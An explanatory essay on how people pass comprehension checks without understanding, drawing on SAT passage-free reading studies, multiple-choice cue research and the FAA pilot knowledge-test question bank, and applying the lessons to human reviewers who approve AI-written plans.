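# How comprehension checks are passed without comprehension, and what this means for people who review AI plans

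## What a comprehension check measures

A comprehension check is a set of questions or tasks meant to show whether a person understands a text, piece of code or plan. Teachers give them after reading assignments, aviation authorities give them to pilots, and employers give them to staff before trusting them with a procedure. A newer group of people who take these checks is reviewers who must approve or reject a plan, code change or piece of research that an AI largely produced. Some people pass without understanding the material, which is a *false pass*.

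Suppose a city's water utility wants to update its pump controllers, the small computers that start and stop the pumps and set their speed. An AI system writes a plan to update the city's forty pumping stations in four stages, beginning with the stations whose failure would matter least. After each stage the operators wait a full day to watch the new software through a morning rush and a quiet night, and every controller keeps a copy of the old software in case they need to go back to it. One engineer at the utility reviews the plan, and can approve it only after correctly answering at least eight of ten multiple-choice questions about it, each with four options. One of the questions is why the operators wait a full day between stages.

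The utility's managers use the ten answers to judge whether the engineer would notice a mistake in the plan, such as a third stage that updates two stations at once when each is the other's backup. *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), a National Research Council report on educational testing, says that testing a person is unlike measuring height or weight, because testers are after "mental representations and processes that are not outwardly visible". A tester has to infer these from what the person says, does or makes in a few situations. The result is an estimate from a sample, here ten answers out of the very many things the engineer could say about the plan. It can also vary for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as which topics came up, the format of the questions, or the engineer's health that day.

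The National Research Council breaks the inference into three parts that have to fit together: a model of competence in the subject, beliefs about which observations would be evidence of it, and a way of interpreting those observations. Part of understanding the pump plan is knowing why the stages are so far apart. A person who knows this would probably pick the right reason from the four options, so the utility counts a right pick as a sign of understanding. But this only predicts the answer from understanding, and the utility has to infer understanding from the answer. It can do that safely only if a person who did *not* understand would probably have picked something else.

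### Five routes to a false pass

*Test-wiseness* is skill at finding the right answer from features of the test itself, without knowing the material. For example, an engineer who has never opened the pump plan can pick the right answer out of four because it is the only one that sounds like something a careful engineer would write.

*Preknowledge* means having seen the actual questions or answers before the test. For example, a colleague who took the pump check in the morning sends the engineer a photo of the screen, and by the afternoon the engineer has memorized the ten answer letters.

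*Rehearsal* is preparing answers to expected questions so that one can give them without understanding. The engineer knows that every check at the utility includes a question about returning to the old software, and has learned a stock answer that suits almost any plan.

*Coaching* is preparation that someone else organizes to raise a person's score rather than teach them the subject. For example, the contractor who will install the new software, and who won't be paid until the plan is approved, runs a half-hour session for the engineer on how to pass the utility's checks.

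*Assisted answering* means having another person or an AI supply the answers during the check. For example, an engineer might paste the plan and each question into a chatbot and copy its multiple-choice answers.

These routes overlap in practice, since a coach may hand out leaked questions or drill people in stock answers. They are still worth distinguishing because a defense against one can be useless against another. If the utility rewrites its questions overnight, the photo of yesterday's screen loses most of its value, but the chatbot works as well as before.

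Test-wiseness has the longest research history among testing specialists. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) quotes a 1965 definition by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who described it as a capacity to use the "characteristics and formats of the test", or the situation in which one takes it, to get a high score. They considered this capacity logically independent of knowing the subject, but the two can still be correlated in practice. Tsuchihira gave 67 Japanese university students a 33-item test of test-wiseness and the listening section of a sample TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The correlation between the two scores was 0.38, so one score accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in the other. This is weak evidence. Students' results on the test-wiseness items were not very consistent with one another (a reliability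 of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect), and Tsuchihira concedes that some students may have done better on them simply because they read English better. If the correlation is real, however, people who are good at tests often also know the subject, and no one can tell from a high score alone which of the two produced it.

Preparing for a check is not in itself a problem. An engineer who reads the plan three times, sketches the pipe network and asks a colleague to explain the third stage will score higher and deserves to. The same is true of one who asks a chatbot to explain the plan the evening before, if the explanation sinks in. Even practice with the format can make a check more accurate, since it keeps engineers who understand the plan from failing because of a confusing answer screen. A gain is legitimate if it would carry over to a *fresh item*, a question on the same content that the engineer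 could not have seen or prepared for in that form. Most of the gain from honest study should carry over, but none of the gain from memorizing ten letters does.

The designer of a check can calculate the effect of blind guessing in advance and make it as small as necessary. An engineer who guesses blindly on all ten pump questions has about one chance in 2,400 of getting eight or more right. If the engineer can rule out two wrong options every time and guess between the other two, the chance rises to about one in eighteen. At 62 percent right per question, which still falls well short of knowing the plan, it is about one in five. (All three figures treat the questions as independent.) A modest advantage on every question is therefore a much bigger threat to a check of this length than blind luck, and the designer usually doesn't know how large that advantage is.

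### What a pass is worth

Let *u* be the share of reviewers who understand the plan. Let *s* be the probability that a reviewer who understands it passes, and *g* the probability that a reviewer who does not understand it passes anyway. Then a share *us* of all reviewers understand and pass, and a share (1 − *u*)*g* pass without understanding. The share of passers who understand is therefore

*us* / (*us* + (1 − *u*)*g*).

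Take *u* = 0.6, *s* = 0.95 and *g* = 0.2 as an illustration. Out of 1,000 reviewers, the expected numbers are these:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the plan | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Do not understand it | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Of the 650 reviewers who pass, 570, or about 88 percent, understand the plan. A pass therefore raises the utility's confidence that a randomly picked reviewer understands the plan from 60 percent to about 88 percent, though about one in eight of those who pass still don't understand it. Of the 350 who fail, only 30, or about 9 percent, understand the plan.

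The check's contribution is easier to see if the same calculation is written in odds. Before the check, the odds that a reviewer understands are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by *s*/*g*, which is 4.75 here, and raises them to about 7.1 to 1. A pass is therefore informative only to the extent that people who do not understand the plan fail the check. If *g* were as high as *s*, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the utility's estimate at 60 percent, however difficult the questions looked. If *g* were zero, everyone who passed would understand the plan, even if many people who understood it also failed.

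Designers can try to improve either number. Raising *s* from 0.95 to 1 lifts the share of passers who understand from 87.7 to 88.2 percent, while halving *g* from 0.2 to 0.1 instead lifts it to 93.4 percent. A high *s* still matters because it is unfair and expensive to turn away people who understand, but raising it further when it is already near 1 does little to make a pass better evidence of understanding.

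How strongly a pass indicates understanding also depends on who takes the check. If only a fifth of reviewers understand the plan, perhaps because it is long and they are busy, then with the same *s* and *g*, only 54 percent of those who pass understand it. A utility that tested its questions on its best engineers and then gave them to everyone would overestimate how many of those who pass understand the plan.

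Worse, the utility observes only the pass rate, 65 percent in the table, and none of the three quantities in the formula. The pass rate would also be 65 percent if only half the reviewers understood the plan and *g* were 0.35, but then 73 percent of passers would understand it, rather than 88. One partial remedy is to give people the questions without the plan. Their pass rate, called a *no-source baseline*, measures the effect of test-wiseness and general background knowledge. It doesn't measure the effect of leaks, coaching or chatbots unless the people tested happen to have used them.

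The formula also simplifies by treating understanding as all or nothing. A reviewer may understand the first two stages of the pump plan well and the fourth only vaguely. Whoever relies on the check decides how much understanding is enough. The sensible threshold is the level below which a reviewer would start to miss important mistakes.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Any estimate of *g* describes how people behaved when somebody measured it, and two well-known laws give reasons to expect that behavior to change. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The psychologist Donald Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the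 more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship. Goodhart himself had central banks in mind. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) calls the law a "jocular footnote" to a conference paper and explains what prompted it. Around 1970, research at the Bank of England had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for giving up direct controls on credit, and within a couple of years the relationship for broad money, its preferred indicator, had broken down. The relationship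 for a narrower definition of money, on which the Bank relied less, stayed stable. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the central bank's chosen indicator almost always failed worst. This is only an analogy for comprehension checks, but it suggests that the questions an organization uses will lose their value first, while unused questions on the same material keep theirs.

Some of the effects called Goodhart's law require no bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that if a score is the thing one wants plus some random error, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, and this happens with any imperfect measure. Some of the 80 false passes in the table would be due to such luck. The problem gets worse when the people being measured have their own goals and an incentive to score well. In one case Manheim and Garrabrant describe, these people find a cause of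 the score that the designer overlooked, because it was invisible or never varied at the time, and work on that instead.

Preknowledge fits this description. When the utility first tried out its ten questions, no engineer had seen them, so leaks added nothing to the *g* it measured. Once engineers must pass the check to approve a plan, those with a deadline have a reason to look for a copy of the questions. The second half of Campbell's law also applies, because nobody is reading the plan while an engineer learns the answers.

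## Reading tests answered without the passage

A check can fail even if nobody has leaked the questions, because people can sometimes work out the answers from the questions alone. Researchers have studied this most closely in reading tests, where they can remove the passage and leave everything else unchanged. Much of the work concerns the SAT, an American college admissions test. In the 1990s, its reading section consisted of passages, each followed by several multiple-choice questions with five options, so someone guessing blindly would get 20 percent right on average.

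In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues ran two experiments with 197 college students. Without the passages, the students scored well above chance. Those who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions they found hard tended to be hard for ordinary test-takers, who had the passages. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores on the reading section depend substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages.

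In a 1994 follow-up by Katz and Lautenschlager, college students who saw only the questions got 36 percent right on the old SAT and 43 percent on the SAT-I, the revised version introduced that year, according to FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002). A person who knew the answers to 29 percent of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest would average 43 percent. FairTest is an advocacy group critical of the SAT, so its choice of studies is hardly neutral, but researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the test, accepted the basic finding.

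In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, and then asked them which strategies they had used. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, a short report for *Education Week*, says that there were 350 students and that Powers and Wilson compared them with 10,000 others who had taken the new test in trials. The 350 did better than chance but worse than the students who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. Because Powers and Wilson had picked verbally able students, the comparison probably understates how much the passages helped.

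The students most often said they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions, or had worked out the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options together. Suppose one question asks why critics changed their minds about a painter, and another asks what the painter learned from early failures. A student can infer that the passage describes a late success, and then reject an option in a third question in which the author dismisses the painter's work. These two strategies also led to right answers more often than the others Powers and Wilson asked about.

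Revising the SAT did not remove the problem. A 1999 repeat of the experiment, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, used two parallel forms of the new test. Students without passages again did much better than chance, their scores correlated strongly with their SAT Verbal scores, and the analysis classed more than 60 percent of the questions as flawed. Today's digital SAT has short passages with one question each, as College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* explains, so students can no longer compare several questions about the same passage. A check on an AI-written plan usually has many questions about one document, as the older test did.

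### The dispute over what the SAT measured

Freedle and Kostin (1994), two other ETS researchers, argued in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated. They coded reading questions from the SAT and other admissions tests on 65 features, 46 describing the passage and 19 describing the question, and used regression to see which features predicted a question's difficulty. Passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation, while question features explained little. The passages probably would not matter so much if students were mostly ignoring them.

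The strength of this result depends on the type of question. An earlier paper, *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (Freedle and Kostin, 1991), explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in difficulty among 110 questions about a passage's main idea, but only 21 to 29 percent among a wider set of 285 questions that also covered inferences and explicit statements. Freedle and Kostin later applied the method to 337 listening questions from the TOEFL English test, as they reported in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* At least a third of the variation could be explained, mainly by features of the recorded talks. Features of the questions again explained very little.

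Katz's group replied in 1995 with *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, which presents the high correlation between performance with and without the passages as the more important finding. Freedle and Kostin offered an innocent explanation for this correlation in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996). They proposed that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, so the same skill helps in both cases. They also argued that removing the passage makes the test look worse than it is, because students then pool clues from several questions. Students answered a larger share correctly when a missing passage had more questions.

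Katz and two colleagues had already tested for this pooling in 1991 by shuffling the questions. FairTest reports that scores did not fall significantly and stayed above chance. This is some evidence against pooling as the main explanation, though students may still be able to combine some clues from shuffled questions. In *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*, Katz and Lautenschlager (2001) separated the two influences by experiment instead of sorting features into two lists. Factors unrelated to the passage accounted for more than half of the total variation in difficulty and as much as three quarters of the systematic variation.

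The passage-free experiments are more convincing than the lists, because a regression can credit a passage with difficulty that comes from its questions. A passage about an abstract subject tends to come with abstract questions, which are harder to answer with or without it. The experiments prove that a right answer is weak evidence that a student read or understood the particular passage. But Freedle and Kostin make the good point that reconstructing a theme from scattered SAT questions takes reading skill, so the experiments don't prove that the test failed to measure how well people read.

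This is perhaps acceptable to a college, which wants to know how well an applicant reads in general. But the water utility needs to know whether the engineer understands this particular plan, so a question that a good reader can answer without the plan is of little use to it, even if the question measures reading ability well.

### Cues that point to the right answer

Apart from the theme of a missing text, a question can contain smaller cues in its wording. Millman, Bishop and Ebel, whose definition of test-wiseness appears in the previous section, listed many of them in 1965, and Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, reproduces the list. Part of it applies to any test: manage your time, read the instructions, guess when there is no penalty, and use logic to eliminate options. The rest depends on the habits of whoever wrote the questions. The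 main cues for multiple-choice questions are these (the *stem* is the part before the options):

| Cue | How an examinee uses it |
|---|---|
| Length | Pick the option that is noticeably longer than the rest |
| Careful qualification | Pick the option with the most precise or guarded wording |
| Absolute words | Distrust options containing "always", "never" or "all" |
| Absurd options | Reject what cannot be true and choose among the rest |
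| Similar options | If two options amount to the same thing, reject both |
| Opposite options | If two options contradict each other, suspect that one is right |
| Stem-option overlap | Pick the option that repeats or echoes words in the stem |
| Grammar | Reject options that do not fit the stem grammatically |
| Give-away | Use information from another question in the same test |

Other researchers turned lists like this into tests of test-wiseness. Yang recounts that in 1964 Gibb wrote 70 history questions, ten for each of seven cues, and found that college students trained in the cues scored significantly higher than untrained students. Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, wrote two 24-question tests covering six cues, on which 39 new medical students averaged about 65 percent. Nursing and medical students made significant gains on Harvill's test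 after instruction in test-taking, so at least some of this skill can be taught.

One of Harvill's six cues, convergence, came from work by Smith in the early 1980s. A question writer often starts with the right answer and changes one part at a time to get plausible wrong ones. The right answer then has something in common with each of the others. In one of Smith's examples, which Yang repeats, the options are "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". The right answer, "before breakfast", is the only one that involves both food and a time of day. Adults who saw only the options, without the questions, chose the right ones more often than chance.

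Suppose the water utility's managers write this question about the plan to update the pump controllers:

Why do the operators wait a full day after each stage of the update?

- A. To save electricity.
- B. So that the operators can watch the new software under both high and low demand before starting the next stage.
- C. Because the software never works on the first day.
- D. To lower the utility's power use.

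An engineer who has never seen the plan can reject A and D because they mean the same thing and only one option can be right. C contains the word "never" and is absurd, since nobody would approve software that always failed on its first day. That leaves B, which is by far the longest option and repeats "operators" and "stage" from the stem. If another question in the set begins "When the operators compare the morning rush with the quiet night, ...", that is another hint.

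A repaired version would offer four reasons of similar length that a competent engineer might have had. The operators could be waiting for the storage tanks to refill, for the crew to reach the next group of stations, or for the contractor to check the pressure logs. An engineer who hadn't read the plan would then find it much harder to pick the reason it gives.

Professional test writers leave cues too. Yang had 390 Chinese students take a practice version of the TOEFL and a separate test of test-wiseness. Two judges marked the TOEFL questions that seemed to contain cues, and Yang counted a question as susceptible only if the students' answers supported the judges' view. Across the listening and reading sections, 48 to 64 percent of the questions met this standard, and the students scored significantly higher on them than on the other questions. These results don't establish how many right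 answers came from cues, because an absurd option, for example, also makes a question easier for someone who knows English well.

Yang then asked 40 of the students to think aloud as they answered selected questions. The 23 test-wise students did better on the susceptible TOEFL questions than the 17 test-naive ones, but they also had more academic knowledge, so the cues can't explain the whole difference. Knowledge and cues probably work together, since many of the cues require a little knowledge of the subject, such as enough about pumps to recognize an absurd option. Rogers and Bateson, whose model Yang used, divide a test score into answers the examinee knew, lucky blind guesses, answers found through cues, and lucky guesses among the options left after eliminating some.

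For the same reason, cues can help a reviewer who has skimmed the plan much more than one who hasn't opened it. Suppose an engineer knows the answers to five of the ten pump questions, and therefore needs three of the other five to pass. With blind guesses among four options, the chance of this is about one in ten. If cues and background knowledge raise the success rate on those five questions to 43 percent, as on the passage-free SAT-I, the chance is about 37 percent. An engineer who knows none of the answers and gets 43 percent on all ten questions passes only about one time in fifty. (These figures again treat the questions as independent.)

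### Measuring a no-source baseline

The utility can run a no-source baseline, as the SAT researchers did, instead of trying to find every cue by inspection. The people who answer without the plan should be similar to the real reviewers; engineers from a neighboring utility would be suitable. They should see all ten questions together, because the reviewers will, and one question may help them answer another.

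If twenty such engineers guessed blindly on a four-option question, about five would get it right. Ten or more would do so only about 1.4 percent of the time. If twelve engineers get a question right, it very probably contains a cue, or they can answer it from general knowledge. Rewording the question helps remove cues, but engineers may still be able to answer it from general knowledge. For example, if asked which stations the plan updates first, most experienced engineers would guess the ones whose failure matters least, because careful updates usually start with those.

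Asking people whether they guessed is no substitute for giving them the questions without the plan. Roberson (2020), in *Test-wiseness and background knowledge*, gave participants questions from a collection written for introductory psychology courses. They averaged 41 percent on the four-option questions, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. Those who said they had previously learned the material were not significantly more accurate than those who said they had guessed.

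A question needs a low baseline to test comprehension, but a low baseline isn't enough. Hardly anyone could give the serial number of the controller at station 12 without the plan, but an engineer who understood the plan might not remember it either. The utility should also give the questions to a few people who have studied the plan carefully, and keep the questions that this group usually gets right and the engineers without the plan usually get wrong.

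Changing the question format can also help. Suvorov tracked the eye movements of 40 English learners during a listening test, and compared ordinary four-option questions with ones that required a true-or-false judgment on each option. The learners used test-wiseness strategies less often on the true-or-false version, which was also harder. The strategies still had a statistically significant effect on scores in both formats, so questions in the true-or-false format need a baseline too.

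The same applies when a language model writes the questions, as it may for the quizzes that some programmers must pass before merging AI-written code. Given the pump plan, a model might write one full, careful answer based on the text and three short wrong ones. The utility can check for this by running the baseline on the finished questions, whether a person or a model wrote them. It can also try the questions, without the plan, on a second language model, which is quicker than recruiting twenty engineers. But the model may know more about pump control than the engineers do, so the questions it gets right are worth examining first, though an engineer might not be able to guess them.

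## Pilot exams with known questions and known scenarios

For almost twenty years, American pilots could read the questions and answers of their written exams in advance, unlike the students in the SAT experiments, who had never seen their questions. Anyone who wants a private pilot certificate in the United States must pass a multiple-choice *knowledge test* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as well as an oral exam and a test flight. The FAA assembles each knowledge test from an *item bank*, a fixed collection of questions, and it made these banks public in the mid-1980s. By the early 2000s, the private pilot bank had 915 three-option questions, and each applicant answered 60 of them.

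Preknowledge was therefore legal and open to everyone. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests*, a NASA report (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004), describes several ways of using it. The crudest was a set of flash cards with the FAA's question number on one side and the letter of the right answer on the other, so that a student never had to read the question. Other tricks linked the answer to a word in the question. The answer to a flight-planning question involving Addison airport was traditionally A. The answer to another, about a flight to Redbird airport, was 8 minutes, which students could remember by picturing a red bird flying in a figure eight. Such tricks saved the most work on questions that otherwise required long calculations.

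### Completion times

Applicants took the tests on computers, which recorded how long they spent. Casner and colleagues reproduce some of the FAA's figures from 2002:

| | Average time | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Private pilot test | 73 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Instrument rating test | 79 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Commercial pilot test | 91 minutes | 11 minutes |
| One question on how long a plane can circle before it must divert | 569 seconds | 6 seconds |
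| One question on the time, heading, distance and fuel for a descent | 195 seconds | 5 seconds |

Two minutes for 60 questions is two seconds per question, which is too little time to read them. The descent question gives ten lines of data, and nobody can do the calculation in five seconds. AVweb's *The Pilot's Lounge #70*, a report on a December 2003 meeting between the FAA and aviation educators, says that some applicants finished in under ten minutes with excellent scores, so random guessing doesn't explain all the fast times. It could still explain the very shortest ones, if those applicants gave up and clicked at random.

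These times prove that some people had memorized answers, but not that they lacked understanding. Casner and colleagues point out that an applicant could learn the subject properly and then memorize the bank as well, to finish the test faster. Test scores don't settle the question either. A 2001 study by Flouris compared students from a university ground school that discouraged memorization with students who had studied on their own, and found no significant difference in their FAA scores. The ground school may have taught no better than self-study, or the test may have been unable to detect the difference.

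### The NASA experiment

Casner and colleagues therefore gave a second test to 48 student pilots recruited at flight schools in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most took it directly after the FAA test, and the rest within three days. The students did not know the details of the experiment and had no reason to prepare for it. They answered anonymously on paper, without a time limit, and could use the same calculators and other aids as in the FAA test.

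The experiment distinguished *skills questions*, which require a procedure such as reading a chart or planning a flight, from *knowledge questions*, which ask for a fact or for reasoning about a concept. Casner and colleagues drew questions of both kinds at random from the FAA's bank, left some as they were, and altered the others. This gave six types:

| Question type | Change to the FAA's question | Average score |
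|---|---|---|
| Unaltered skills | None | 87.9% |
| Changed-data skills | Same task with different data | 73.8% |
| Unaltered knowledge | None | 87.5% |
| Shuffled knowledge | Same options in a different order | No different from unaltered |
| Reworded knowledge | Sentences rearranged, minor words replaced | No different from unaltered |
| Different knowledge | A new question about the same concept | 64.6% |

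One group of students took a 50-question test containing the first five types, and the other took a 20-question test that compared unaltered knowledge questions with new ones. Both drops in the table, of 14.1 and 22.9 percentage points, were far too large to plausibly be due to chance. The average score on the new questions was also below the FAA's pass mark.

A student who remembered only that the answer was B would have scored badly once the options were shuffled, and one who recognized questions by their exact phrasing would have done worse once they were reworded. Neither change made a difference, so these students had read the knowledge questions and knew what the right answers said, which is better than Casner and colleagues had feared.

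Changing the data exposed a different weakness. In one of the skills questions, the student must find the wind and temperature in a coded weather report from another pilot. The altered version asks for the same information from a different report. A student who can read the code should find both versions equally easy, while one who has memorized "080 degrees at 21 knots" has to guess on the altered one.

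Three flight instructors wrote the new knowledge questions and revised them until they agreed that each one tested the same concept as the original and was no harder. Two of the FAA's questions, for example, concerned wing flaps, the hinged panels at the back of a wing. In both, the right answer was that flaps let a pilot descend more steeply without speeding up. The instructors' question also asked for a purpose of flaps, but the right answer was that they make it safe to fly more slowly during approach and landing. Someone who had learned the FAA's two answers might not know the third, although understanding how flaps change a wing's lift and drag would be enough to answer all three questions.

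The fall in scores gives a rough estimate of how many right answers came from memory alone. Suppose students who have memorized an answer but can't work it out guess blindly once the data change. With three options, they still get a third of those questions right on average, so the score falls by two thirds of the points that came from memory alone. A fall of 14.1 points then means that about 21 of the original 87.9 points came from memory alone. The same reasoning gives about 34 of the 87.5 points on knowledge questions, though this second figure depends heavily on the new questions having been as easy as the old ones.

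The spread of the scores suggests that the two falls had different causes. Each student answered ten questions of each type, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 14 points on the changed-data questions. The actual figure was 18, which suggests that some students could do the calculations and others couldn't. On the new knowledge questions, luck alone would produce about 15 points, but the actual figure was only 12. Scores on these questions seem to have fallen fairly evenly across students, which could mean that nearly all of them had learned the facts in the question bank and little related material, or that the new questions were simply harder.

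Casner and colleagues concede that the new questions may have been harder or may have differed in content, despite the instructors' efforts. They could have checked this by giving both sets to pilots who had never seen the FAA's bank, such as pilots trained abroad, but did not. The result for changed data is more convincing, because a second weather report in the same code is unlikely to be much harder than the first. Casner and colleagues also concede that some students may have accepted a lower score to save time rather than work through unfamiliar questions. They reply that even these students must have answered the original questions from memory, because working those out would have taken the same effort.

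Casner and colleagues accept some memorization, because some of what a pilot must know is arbitrary. For example, Class D airspace, the controlled airspace around certain airports, normally reaches 2,500 feet above the ground, and students simply have to memorize that number. A beginner's understanding of flaps may also be little more than a collection of facts until experience connects them. For such material, the researchers recommend a question bank that covers all the necessary facts, so that anyone who memorizes it has learned what they need. The private pilot bank did not cover them all, and the researchers warn that some applicants may have gaps in their knowledge despite receiving a document certifying that they have none.

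### The end of the public bank

In July 2003 the FAA made three changes, partly in response to the NASA work. It removed the question numbers from the published questions, which made the flash cards useless. It began to shuffle the answer options. It also published only a few examples of each type of skills question and used different data in the real tests.

When the FAA began shuffling answer options, average scores fell immediately, according to AVweb. Some applicants complained in the test's remarks section that the answers were in the wrong order and that they had to read each one. Two differences may explain why shuffling did not lower scores in the NASA experiment. Casner and colleagues shuffled the options only on knowledge questions, and they suspected that students were more likely to memorize answer letters for the long calculations. Their participants were also volunteers, while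 the FAA shuffled the options for everyone.

Casner and colleagues noticed that an applicant can still guess at every skills question and pass. These questions take so long that any one test contains only a few, and each counts for no more than a simple question of fact. Giving them more weight could help, but an applicant would then lose several points for a small arithmetic mistake.

At the December 2003 meeting, the FAA proposed to go further and publish only one question from each group of similar ones. This caused the fiercest argument of the day. Some educators objected that several official answers were wrong, so instructors needed to see the questions to warn their students. AVweb gives the example of a question on the airline transport pilot exam about whom to notify of a suspected radioactive leak from a shipment. The official answer was an energy agency that the US government had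 abolished in 1977. For about 27 years, applicants who knew the current rules were at a disadvantage, because only those who had memorized the answer or guessed what the FAA wanted could be sure of getting the question right.

Others at the meeting wondered whether secrecy would work. In the late 1960s, before the FAA published its questions, one aviation education company had offered applicants cash for every test question they memorized and reported back. Some participants wanted the FAA to tell applicants which questions they had missed, so that instructors could go over them. But applicants could then deliberately miss every unfamiliar question to collect the unpublished ones.

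The FAA stopped publishing its live questions in about 2004. This brought it closer to European countries, Australia and India, which gave students sample questions but not the real ones. By 2011, commercial publishers were selling study guides with close approximations of the live questions, according to Wood (2011), *Sharp rise in failures after changes to FAA Knowledge Test question banks*, in *General Aviation News*. One publisher, Gleim, advertised "the easiest, fastest, and least-expensive means of passing".

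### The unannounced change of 2011

In early 2011 the FAA replaced many test questions without telling anyone. The change affected at least the tests for airline transport pilots and flight engineers, and the fundamentals of instruction test for flight instructors. Many more applicants than usual failed. Some university flight programs also found that their students' results on the real instrument test no longer matched their practice results. The National Association of Flight Instructors and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association asked the FAA to restore the old questions, let those who had failed try again, and erase the failures from their records.

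Neither Wood nor the instructors' association gives a failure rate. One instructor who responded to a survey that spring mentions a 50 percent rate but doesn't say for which test. So the size of the jump is uncertain, although the FAA's critics and supporters agreed that it happened.

The simplest explanation for the failures is that applicants had been memorizing the study guides and couldn't answer unfamiliar questions. The new questions may also have been flawed. Goyer (2011), in *Going Direct*, a column in *Flying* magazine, argued that many of them were hard to answer correctly even for people who knew the subject. In Goyer's view, the FAA had expected to prove that applicants were gaming the test, but had proved only that it could make them fail. When Goyer asked about the failures, the head of the FAA essentially replied that applicants should study harder.

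A survey by the Society of Aviation and Flight Educators (SAFE), *Should the FAA notify the flight training industry before it makes changes* (2011), supports part of this complaint. It collected answers from 191 people, nearly all current or former instructors. In their comments, instructors described ambiguous questions, badly printed charts, and numerical options so close together that an applicant could do the calculation correctly and still choose the wrong one. One applicant could answer a question about navigating by the stars only because of earlier work as a Navy navigator. Failing such questions is weak evidence that someone can't fly safely.

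Overall, 69 percent of respondents thought the FAA should announce changes in advance. Among those with experience as official examiners, who test applicants in person after they pass the written exam, 59 percent thought it should not. This was a small group, about 27 people, but they were in the best position to see how well a passing score reflected what an applicant knew.

This dispute mixed up two demands. Applicants can reasonably want to know which subjects a test covers, and object to questions with no defensible answer. Wanting advance notice of the questions themselves is much less reasonable, and even the instructors' association agreed that applicants shouldn't pass by memorizing sample questions. SAFE suggested meeting the first demand without the second by publishing a standard that lists what applicants must know in each subject. The FAA could also have found out how many of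 the failures were due to bad questions by first trying the new ones on pilots whose competence nobody doubted.

Two years later, Counts's master's thesis, *Airmen Written Testing* (2013), examined how students were preparing. Of 41 flight students at Middle Tennessee State University, 88 percent agreed that they had tried to memorize questions and answers from commercial guides, and the same share said they had recognized more than 60 percent of the questions on their real test. Ninety-five percent considered the guides an effective way to prepare for the exam, but only 56 percent agreed that the guides had prepared them to be safe and effective pilots.

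Counts also gave the students 10 to 12 unpublished questions on subjects from their exam. They averaged 77.4 percent on these, compared with 84.7 percent on the FAA's test. The difference was statistically significant, but not after Counts left out one ambiguous question, which raised the average to 80.2 percent. This is weaker evidence of shallow learning than the NASA result. The unpublished questions covered basic points that an expert panel had checked for clarity, so they may have been easier than the new questions in the NASA experiment. Students may also have learned more from imperfect copies of the bank than earlier students had from the bank itself.

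Meanwhile, a committee of FAA and industry representatives had recommended that the FAA make the question bank public again by the end of 2012, with some safeguards. The FAA would remove the numbers from calculation questions and any detail that decided the right answer, such as wind direction, from questions about risk. For plain facts, it would publish enough questions to cover the subject broadly, which is close to what Casner and colleagues had recommended. Counts was suspicious because the committee also wanted an advisory group that included companies selling study guides, which profit if applicants can expect familiar questions. In August 2013, after the committee's deadline, the FAA was still publishing only samples. In 2016 it introduced the Airman Certification Standards, which set out what an applicant for each certificate must know. This was similar to what SAFE had suggested.

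### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Besides passing written exams, airline pilots must regularly show in a flight simulator that they can handle emergencies. They can't pass these checks by memorizing answer letters, because they have to fly the aircraft. But they often know which emergency is coming and when, because the rules require standard scenarios.

Steve Casner, the NASA psychologist who led the question-bank experiment, studied the effect of this with two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They published the results in 2013. Their subjects were 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, whom Aviation Week's *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable* describes as seasoned captains and first officers. In a realistic 747 simulator, the pilots faced three emergencies that they had practiced many times. These were a stall, in which the wings lose lift from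 meeting the air at too steep an angle, low-level wind shear, which is a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) describes a study of 18 pilots, all of whom responded correctly to every emergency presented in the form used in training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in forms the pilots had not met in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, took longer to respond, and differed much more from one another in what they did.

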